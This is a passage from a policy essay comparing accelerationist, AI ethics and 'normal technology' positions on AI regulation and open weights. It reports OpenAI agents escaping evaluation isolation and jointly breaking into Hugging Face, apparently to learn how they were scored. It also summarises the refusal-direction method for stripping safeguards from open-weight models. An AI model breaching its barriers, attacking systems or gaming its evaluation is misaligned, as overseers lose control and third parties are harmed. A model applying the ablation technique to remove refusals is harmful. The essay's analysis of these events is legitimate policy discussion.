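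Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The same banks are now much larger, which he takes as proof that they captured the law. Banks can grow for many reasons, so their growth alone does not show that, but established companies do often shape the rules they must follow.

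He also fears that ideologues will take control of the restrictions on AI. Once a government or company has a system for restricting even the worst speech, he argues, officials and activists will keep demanding that it restrict more. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so the people who set its limits would have far more power than any social media moderator.

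David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's first AI czar, voiced the same suspicion in September 2026. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers of AI, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

Motives are poor evidence here, because the same behaviour often fits both sincerity and self-interest. Dario Amodei wants a law that would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. He could want this sincerely, because voluntary restraint lets reckless companies pull ahead, or out of self-interest, because regulation is hard on newcomers. Jacobs notes that Andreessen, too, gets richer if governments take his advice. Andreessen concedes that exposing people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer.

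### Competition instead of permission

Accelerationists offer competition as their own safeguard. Andreessen borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that knowledge about what people need is scattered among buyers and sellers. Prices combine this knowledge, most of which a central planner never sees. Beff Jezos and bayeslord extend this argument to regulators, who they say rely on crude models of a chaotic system. They argue that even total surveillance would not help, because officials would still have to simplify what they saw until a human could follow it. They also consider central control fragile, since corruption at the top affects everything below.

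Accelerationists' most precise argument, that rules that make companies alike slow improvement, uses a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In the theorem's simplest form, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness among its members. The same mathematics applies to companies that grow at different constant rates. Suppose that two companies of equal size grow at 0% and 10% a year. The average is 5% and the variance is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, so the average growth rate, weighted by size, initially rises by 0.25 percentage points a year as the faster company's share grows. If the two grow at 4% and 6%, it initially rises by only 0.01 points a year.

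The theorem concerns whatever selection rewards, which may not be what people want. A factory that dumps its waste in the river can outgrow one that pays to treat it. Selection also requires some competitors to survive, so variety is valuable when a failed experiment ruins one company and the others learn from it, but not when a single failure can ruin everyone. Fortune (2023) complained that Andreessen describes markets as spiralling endlessly upward without mentioning centuries of crashes. But economies recovered from those crashes, and his argument requires failures to be recoverable.

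Sacks made a more empirical version of the argument in August 2025, when he wrote on X that the pessimists had expected one model to improve itself and pull far ahead of the rest, but the leading models were clustering at similar levels. If no AI is far ahead, the AIs can check one another. Similar abilities do not guarantee this, however, because rival AIs might cooperate or share the same flaw.

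On this view, companies should pay for the harm they cause rather than ask permission first. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability, not an approval regime, to discipline AI developers. Europe will test part of this idea when its own strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability makes companies careful about damage they can afford to pay for, but it works badly for disasters that would bankrupt them and not at all for one that nobody survives.

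Andreessen's policy plan follows from these views. He argues that big companies and start-ups should build AI as fast as they can, without government protection from each other, and that free software should face no regulatory barriers. He also wants governments to help build defences against misuse, and the West to make sure it beats China.

### Post-humanists, nationalists and sceptics

People can support most of this plan for very different reasons, and some of those reasons contradict each other.

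The founders of e/acc put intelligence ahead of the human species. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and Jezos describes himself as a post-humanist. He expects minds will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars, where most of the universe's energy is. Someone with this view could accept much of MIRI's forecast, in which machines replace people, and still want to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky held a similar position in 1998.

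Jezos and bayeslord address the worry that the successors might be intelligent but unconscious. They answer that such "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones, but they give no evidence for this. The claim is important to their case because a civilisation of unconscious machines would not preserve what they call "the light of consciousness".

A reader commenting beneath their post raises a more basic objection. The reader imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body's nutrients feed younger organisms. The doctor would be wrong to let her die even if the biology were correct. Likewise, even if physics favours civilisations that use more energy, people need some further reason to help them along.

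Andreessen lists both founders of e/acc among the "patron saints" of his manifesto, but he does not share their indifference to the human species. He writes that people will always be the masters of technology, and he hopes there will be 50 billion or more people on Earth and other planets. He and Jezos would oppose many of the same laws, but they disagree about whether humans should remain in charge.

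The Tech Right (the investors, founders and officials who brought accelerationist positions into Trump's second administration) cares more about markets and American power. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, summarises the approach Sacks helped design as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat. In June 2026 Sacks warned that the United States had a lead of only six to nine months and could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A lead that small makes even short delays look dangerous, but the Tech Right's allies disagree about whether it also justifies restricting chip sales.

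This version of accelerationism also suits its supporters financially. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a campaign group critical of Sacks, notes that his firm Craft Ventures has invested in the defence contractor Anduril and the AI coding company Replit. This accelerationism also gives the state a larger role than Hayek would have supported. Andreessen says central planning is doomed, yet wants companies, scientists and governments to work "in concert" for American dominance of AI. Post-humanists, by contrast, have no obvious reason to care which country builds the first superintelligence.

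Other opponents of heavy regulation doubt that today's AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. The best known is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He expects machines to match human intelligence eventually, but not by enlarging language models. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that a machine needs a "world model", an internal simulation that predicts the effects of its actions. Children learn most of what such a model contains by watching and touching things, and text contains little of it.

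In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun also gave a mathematical reason for doubt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000.

The formula holds only if errors are independent and the model can never correct them. Newer models check their work and abandon bad approaches, and their success with long mathematical proofs is strong evidence against the idea that mistakes must overwhelm any long chain of reasoning. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, because a machine can prove theorems without understanding what happens when someone drops a glass.

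LeCun also argues that even very intelligent machines need not be dangerous. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone does not produce this drive. MIRI would reply that an AI could want control because control is useful for almost any goal. LeCun's answer is to build goals and limits into the machine's design, which is a plan for making AI safe rather than a reason to expect it to be safe without such measures. He wants governments to regulate products that use AI, but not research.

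Accelerationists have no shared view of AGI timelines. Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff" in his manifesto, and e/acc's founders want to bring superhuman machines closer, while LeCun thinks the industry is largely taking the wrong approach. A person's opposition to regulating AI research therefore does not indicate when they expect AGI.

### How e/acc reached government without its name

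The e/acc label was most visible in 2023, when Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added it to their social media profiles. It seems to have faded since. Basu's account of the movement's influence in September 2026 uses the term "accelerationism" throughout and never mentions e/acc. Perhaps politicians found the policies easier to adopt without e/acc's philosophy, in which machines may replace people.

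In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Trump has since taken up the movement's vocabulary. In September 2026 he called for an "AI Force" to fight "doomers", the accelerationists' word for people who fear AI (Curi 2026, *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*). He dismissed AI's threat to human existence as a hoax and said he would not allow a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*.

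Much of this influence comes through *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks hosts with three other investors and entrepreneurs. Sacks and another host, David Friedberg, sit on the president's science council with Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. At the podcast's conference that September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, paused an onstage interview to take a call from Trump, who told the cheering audience that fears of catastrophe were a hoax.

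Sacks no longer works in the White House, but Basu describes him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president. As a temporary government employee, he could serve only 130 days, which ran out in March 2026 (Mitchell, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026). He then became co-chair of the science council. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became czar in October (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Clayton had recently argued against a pause on the grounds that other countries would continue.

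Accelerationists have not run AI policy alone. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, spent eight months coordinating the agencies that dealt with AI. In May 2026 the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that it considered a plan to review the most advanced models before release, allowing 90 days for each. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was too long for such a fast-moving field and would help China, and Trump weakened the plan. After meeting AI executives in late September, he instead announced a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews.

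The Tech Right's commitments to free companies and to national victory can also conflict. When Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower development that September, Sacks told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this as a challenge to the companies' sincerity. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks says of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", so NPR goes too far in describing him as having backed Amodei and Altman's warnings. He accepts a company's right to slow down without accepting its reasons. Trump's promise to prevent a slowdown leaves less room for that right. Sacks's principle allows Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model, while Trump's would forbid it.

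### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

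The agents attacked a company without authorisation, and they did not have to come alive to do it. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's assurance that AI has no goals and remains under its owners' control. The agents' cooperation also casts some doubt on the idea that AIs will keep each other in check, although they all belonged to one company, and agents built by rivals might have behaved differently.

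Accelerationists can reply best by dropping the claim that AI cannot pursue goals of its own and defending trial and error. They can argue that agents that cheat to improve a test score are a long way from agents that want to conquer the world. The barriers isolating the agents failed, but engineers know how to build stronger ones. Investigators worked out much of what had happened within weeks, so other companies could learn from it, and OpenAI can be made to pay for the damage. Officials who understood the agents less well than OpenAI did might have approved the same test. Banning such tests would have left the weakness undiscovered until more capable agents found it.

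This is a good defence of learning from failures as small as this one. It also needs a reason to expect failures to stay small as AI becomes more capable, because an agent that breaks through barriers to get a score is behaving much as MIRI predicted. The only reasons in Andreessen's essays are the hope that defensive AI will keep pace and the claim about goals, which the reply has already abandoned.

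## The AI ethics package

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the public argument was about rogue machines. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Amber Sinha complained that safety fears had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that September, and argued that talk of superintelligent minds misdirects public concern and derails policy.

The AI ethics camp focuses on the companies that build and sell AI. It sees AI as a set of products, and it holds that the people these products hurt usually have little power to object. It also argues that predictions of superintelligence make the companies look more important than they are and give them an excuse for the damage. The camp therefore wants to hold the companies accountable through labour law, civil rights law and limits on corporate concentration.

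### Products and their makers

The camp's best-known short statement dates from March 2023 and responds to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The letter called for a six-month pause in training AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published the statement within days to disagree with the letter.

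They published their reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google. According to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

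The wording matters because it can hide who is legally responsible. Saying that "AI" turned down a patient's insurance claim makes the refusal sound like a side effect of progress. Saying that an insurer bought software and let it reject claims identifies a company that a court can require to justify its actions.

The four did support some of the letter's proposals. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them endorsing watermarks that would help people tell real media from synthetic, but complaining that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such ideas. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

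Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) make the case at much greater length in *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute. They argue that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us", citing immigration enforcement as one example. The data company Palantir sells the US government a database that agents use to decide whom to arrest in raids. They can search it by hundreds of categories, including physical characteristics and workplace. People in the database cannot opt out, and they know so little about how such tools work that they struggle to contest mistakes. Officials who have arrest targets to meet can benefit from even a faulty system.

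People with some power of their own, such as a union, can push back against harmful software, though most people affected by such software have no union. Unionized nurses at the hospital group Kaiser Permanente stopped the introduction of software that underestimated how sick patients were, and therefore how many nurses they needed.

AI Now also worries about who owns the technology. Training the largest models takes money, data and computing power that few companies have. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic, although both startups may look like challengers to the technology giants. Brennan and colleagues therefore think the question is whether OpenAI's power, linked to Microsoft's, is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful.

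### How superintelligence helps its makers

People can use the promise of superintelligence to justify almost any present harm. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" and cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate. He argued that people are bad at cooperating to stop climate change anyway, so it is better to build data centres and hope that AI solves the problem. Nobody can check such a promise until AGI arrives, but companies build the data centres before then.

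Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, make a similar argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). In an extract, *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, they argue that AGI and superintelligence are fuzzy terms that mainly serve corporate hype. Another extract, Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, traces this hype to the Cold War, when AI researchers won military funding with huge claims, little evidence and talk of beating the Soviets. Bender and Hanna think today's promoters do the same, but mainly to raise their companies' market value.

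The camp thinks warnings of extinction also help the companies, because they depict AI as immensely powerful. O'Sullivan (2025) adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from what they are building. Sam Altman's behaviour in 2023 lends this some support. He signed a 22-word statement about the risk of extinction around the time he suggested that OpenAI might have to leave Europe because of a planned law on matters such as copyright, privacy and policing (Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future*).

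The charge that extinction warnings serve AI companies is more convincing as a claim about effects than about motives. Altman could sincerely fear extinction and still dislike copyright rules. MIRI sells no AI and wants governments to shut down the companies its warnings supposedly benefit. But a company can profit from someone else's sincere warning, and investors may take a warning that AI could kill everyone as a sign that it will be worth a lot. On the separate question of whether such warnings distract from present harms, the experiments found no consistent effect.

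### Bright lines, unions and break-ups

Brennan and colleagues call their policy "zero trust" because they do not think companies will restrain themselves. They want simple bans on the most harmful uses of AI, such as detecting emotions, denying health insurance claims, and using surveillance data to set individuals' prices or wages. For other uses, companies would have to prove that their systems work and are not harmful, instead of victims having to prove otherwise.

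People in the AI ethics camp prefer bans to audits and risk assessments, because they think these have often strengthened the biggest companies and because enforcing them takes well-staffed regulators. Dario Amodei's proposed law relies heavily on audits and risk assessments. The ethics camp does want testing, but by outsiders, so that companies are not "grading their own homework". They would also keep large general-purpose models out of weapons, power grids and nuclear facilities until the models pass traditional engineering safety tests, a restriction that someone at MIRI could readily support.

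To reduce the companies' power, AI Now would bar cloud computing firms from the market for such models. It would also make companies delete any model trained on unlawfully obtained data, a penalty US regulators have already used. Unions would be a further check. Pennsylvania's state employees, for example, have negotiated a board of workers to oversee the state's use of generative AI.

### Which positions follow

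The AI ethics camp starts from concern about present harms, which leads easily to support for regulation. But governments buy much of the software the camp objects to, so it wants the state to restrain companies and also wants limits on the state. This helps explain why AI Now puts so much faith in unions and local campaigns.

The camp's positions on extinction and timelines need a further premise, since AI products could be harmful and AI companies powerful even if AGI arrived next year. The camp mostly doubts that AGI is a meaningful goal or that current methods will reach it. AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only current approaches, so someone who expected a better method within a year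 could have given the same answer.

If AGI is a marketing term, then forecasts of its arrival are advertising and the risk that it kills everyone is close to zero. Both conclusions depend on a judgement about technology. The argument about power doesn't require that judgement or support it.

### One ideology or two?

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the safety and accelerationist camps are branches of a single ideology. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism closely resembles Extropianism. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

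In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI rests on values that go back to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They believe the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI. They say these people produce systems that harm marginalised groups and use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, rather than one system meant to do everything.

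The two camps' shared roots in the Extropian mailing list give the thesis some support. Even a critic, the writer Ozy Brennan, grants in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen share important assumptions, including that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise share a belief in elections, which a medieval peasant would find more striking than their disagreements.

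Ozy Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. If someone who accepts one of the seven had an independent 80% chance of accepting each of the others, the probability of their accepting all seven would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. Real beliefs are probably not independent, which would raise the figure, but a seven-part label still requires evidence that people hold these beliefs together.

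Globaia, which publishes a summary of the paper, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that the claim concerns the ideologies driving the race to AGI. That answers the complaint, but the thesis then explains where the ambition came from better than it explains what any particular member of either camp believes. The label "TESCREAList" also doesn't help predict someone's views on regulation, since it covers both Yudkowsky, who would ban superintelligence, and Andreessen, who calls delay a form of murder.

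Ozy Brennan also argues that the dispute is really about facts. If AI might cause extinction within 30 years, it deserves urgent attention, and a person needs no unusual philosophy to think so. This is mostly right, though philosophy matters more when the estimated risk is tiny, because only a very large number of future people could then outweigh the benefits lost to delay. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so agrees with MIRI on policy while rejecting its outlook.

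The eugenics claim also can't show that a forecast about AI is false, because a forecast's truth doesn't depend on who first hoped or feared it would come true. If the claim is correct, though, it gives people a good reason to look for old prejudices in new systems.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan shares the ethics camp's doubts about superintelligence, and AI Now thanks him, among others, for contributing to *Artificial Power*. But he and Sayash Kapoor set out a different programme in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

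"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages of technological change: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and society reorganises around them. A breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

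An example from medicine shows why people are slow to trust AI with important decisions. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

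Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but they deny that capability must bring power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people who expect superintelligence concentrate on giving AI safe goals because they doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep AI from gaining dangerous power by restricting its access, monitoring it, and shutting it down automatically when something goes wrong. They regard catastrophic misalignment as "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. They worry more about inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power.

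An AI ethics advocate might agree with nearly everything so far, but the remedies differ. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to get better at absorbing shocks and want useful AI to spread, which Narayanan put on a slide as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." AI Now wants a programme of innovation "without AI at the center". In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026), a critic of AI in education, rejects the whole idea of AI as normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that only someone inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" could take them for sceptics.

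They also made testable predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because skilled people are already close to the limit. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests, so this result does not refute the prediction, but the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion now looks much weaker.

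*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it. Narayanan now allows for one such break: in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement occurs. In a separate note, he argues that fully automated self-improvement would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. This position is close to Amodei's speed limit, though Narayanan arrives at it for very different reasons.

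### Opponents who need no theory of AI

Many people on the left oppose AI companies without sharing the ethics camp's theory of hype. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) lists their usual complaints: AI uses enormous amounts of energy, its makers take creative work without permission or payment, and they exploit the workers in poor countries who label their data. The essay also urges scientists not to give up on AI, so a person can accept all of these complaints and still want the technology to succeed.

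A novelist whose book went into a training set has a grievance whether or not AGI is coming. So do residents whose electricity bills rise because of a new data centre. An Indiana consumer group has called for a halt to the largest data centres, and AI Now notes that free-market groups also object to the tax breaks these centres receive. These campaigns overlap with the ethics camp, but they also attract people who disagree with it about nearly everything else.

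Fear for jobs is in tension with the claim that AI is overhyped, since software that can't do the work should not be able to replace the worker. AI Now answers that employers can use even poor software to cut pay, watch staff more closely and break skilled jobs into worse ones. That can happen, but a union that expects AI to do its members' jobs well has a larger problem and would be unwise to rely on the software's failures.

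### The hype premise after 2026

When people call AI's abilities hype, they may mean that a particular product does less than its seller claims, or that current methods will never match expert thought. The first claim is often true, as it was of Epic's sepsis tool, but the second has become harder to defend over the past year.

In June 2025, AI Now dismissed tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because they measure only "a very narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions". It also cited scholars, including Bender, who argued that AI cannot create, only reflect, compress or remix what people have made. AI was improving rapidly at the time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists AI passing the bar exam in 2023, then earning a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and a gold in July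 2025. A sceptic could fairly reply that exams have known answers and that legal work involves more than passing exams.

In autumn 2026, AI solved problems that had no known answers. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to show that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) described AI solutions to what she considers the two big open problems in optimisation. One refuted the conjecture that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

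Computer checking matters here because the ethics camp complains that the public has to take companies at their word. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a company's publicity cannot change the result. People can also learn from such proofs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that experts had worked through and understood an AI proof of a long-open conjecture about quantum computing.

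The proofs build on existing mathematics, as human proofs do, so someone could still call this remixing. But if remixing can settle questions that experts couldn't answer for decades, the word no longer implies a low limit on what can be achieved.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a checker can immediately show whether an attempt has succeeded. Nursing and teaching provide no such feedback. Even in software, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, Narayanan finds that these companies still need human engineers and release products only moderately faster. Claims about AI's economic effects can therefore be hype even when claims about its abilities are true.

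Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, still insists that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence and are many key innovations away from it. The proofs do not refute him, because a machine can excel at mathematics and lack other abilities, but they make it unreasonable to treat the prospect of superintelligence as a sales pitch. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI progress from its speed. The year's record is strong evidence about direction but weaker evidence about how soon AI will transform everything else.

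### What survives without it

The ethics camp's positions on timelines and extinction have weakened the most. They could still be right, but the claim that AI doesn't work is no longer enough to defend them. They need a new defence, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people can control capable systems by limiting their power.

Arguments based on error also weaken as products improve. More accurate face recognition resolves the objection that it misidentifies dark-skinned people, but makes it easier for the police to follow anyone anywhere. AI Now took a stronger position when it wrote that its case holds "whether or not the technology even works well". An employer has more power over staff if its software can do their jobs than if it only appears to. And if solving great problems takes thousands of agents running at once, whoever owns the computers gains even more power.

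The AI ethics camp's argument for holding companies accountable applies here too. OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, designed the test and put up the barriers that failed. A court can hold the company responsible without deciding whether the agents had goals of their own. But DAIR's statement attributes harm to companies "deploying" automated systems, and these agents did their damage during an internal evaluation. Rules that cover only finished products would not have applied. AI Now demands oversight at every stage of development, which would have included the evaluation. The safety camp also wants this, for its own reasons.

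## Open weights and competition with China

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open model from China instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council about this in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). He considers control of powerful AI by a few companies and countries a greater danger than powerful AI itself.

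Marc Andreessen and the AI Now Institute could both accept that last point, though they agree on little else. Someone at MIRI might reply that a model that helps any defender also helps any attacker, and a security official might be concerned mainly that the model was Chinese. A person's camp is a weaker guide to their position on open weights and China than on other issues, because people often disagree with their allies on these questions and agree with their opponents.

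### What publishing the weights does

Publishing a model's weights means putting a large file of numbers online. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Rounding each weight to half a byte cuts that to 35 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an expensive laptop. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion weights and takes up about 500 gigabytes after the same rounding. Anyone can download a model that big, but few people own a machine that can run it.

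A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on computers it controls, so it can see what users ask, block some requests, ban people who misuse the model, fix faults and withdraw the model. It can do none of this when other people run copies of weights it has published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, since the largest models are useless without them.

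People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Arditi and colleagues showed how little work this can take in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). As a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers averaged these vectors over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference, scaled to length 1, gave them a direction *r* associated with refusing. They then replaced each vector *x* inside the model with

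*x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

which deletes the part of *x* that points along *r* and leaves the rest alone. Across 13 open models with up to 72 billion weights, refusals of harmful requests largely disappeared, while the models' other abilities barely changed. The edit requires no retraining, and anyone can build it permanently into the weights.

Users also trick closed models into giving harmful answers, but the company can respond by changing the model. On the other hand, Arditi and colleagues could study these 13 models only because their developers had published them. Much of what independent researchers know about the internals of language models comes from open models.

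Developers may be able to publish weights more safely by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering out text relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 further training steps, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They could still use dangerous information that a user pasted into a request. The method also looks less promising for preventing hacking, because a model that can find security flaws to fix them can also find them for an attacker.

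### The three camps on release

The safety camp's main objection to open weights follows from its belief that some mistakes cannot be corrected. In 2023 a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines that no AI should cross. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote the group's demand for "immediate termination" of any AI that crossed one, "including all copies". Nobody can terminate every copy of a model that strangers have already downloaded, and MIRI's proposed off switch has the same problem.

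The camp need not oppose every release, since a weak model does little harm whoever uses it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that people should judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much more harm someone could do with it than with existing technology such as search engines. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss, its first open language model since 2019, in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and was at most slightly more dangerous in biology than open models already available.

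Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one release but can mislead over many. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each release looks tolerable, but the total risk rises by ten points.

Some of the camp's best-known members think the argument is overdone. In a 2025 podcast interview, Dario Amodei called open source a "red herring". He said he looks at how good a rival's model is, not whether it is open, and that somebody still has to pay to run a large model.

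Accelerationists favour open weights for the same reasons they favour markets. Anyone can build on a published model without asking its maker, and no company or official can decide what everyone else may do with it. Mark Zuckerberg added in a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that American companies could not keep their weights from Chinese spies, so closing models would mainly hold back start-ups, universities and small businesses that had no other access. If he is right about the spies, keeping models closed, as the safety camp prefers, protects much less than it seems to.

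Open weights don't guarantee the variety that accelerationists value, though. Many companies may adapt the same model into different products that all share a hidden flaw.

People in the AI ethics camp value openness because it lets outsiders check companies' work, but they also see harm from releases that nobody takes responsibility for. The image generator Stable Diffusion is an example of both. Its developers trained early versions on images linked in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of image links and captions. Because the collection was public, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could examine it, and in December 2023 he reported that it included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The collection's owners took it down, but people had already downloaded models trained on it, and some were using them to make more such images.

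The camp also distrusts the word "open". *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), by David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and AI Now's Sarah Myers West, argues that companies use the word to win goodwill and avoid regulation while keeping the resources that matter. Meta called its Llama models open source, but it withheld the training data and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. A small developer who downloads Llama still has to rent computers, often from a technology giant. On this view, publishing weights spreads some power, but much less than its promoters suggest.

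### Open models become a national asset

Washington's interest in open models grew after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which came close to the best American models at reasoning. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan said that open models had "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. It let each developer decide whether to publish its models but promised government support for those that did.

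Supporters of open weights had mostly talked about freedom from gatekeepers, but the plan let them also say that they were helping the country. OpenAI published gpt-oss two weeks after the plan. Zuckerberg, however, was moving away from openness. In a July 2025 letter on superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", a concern he shared with the safety camp.

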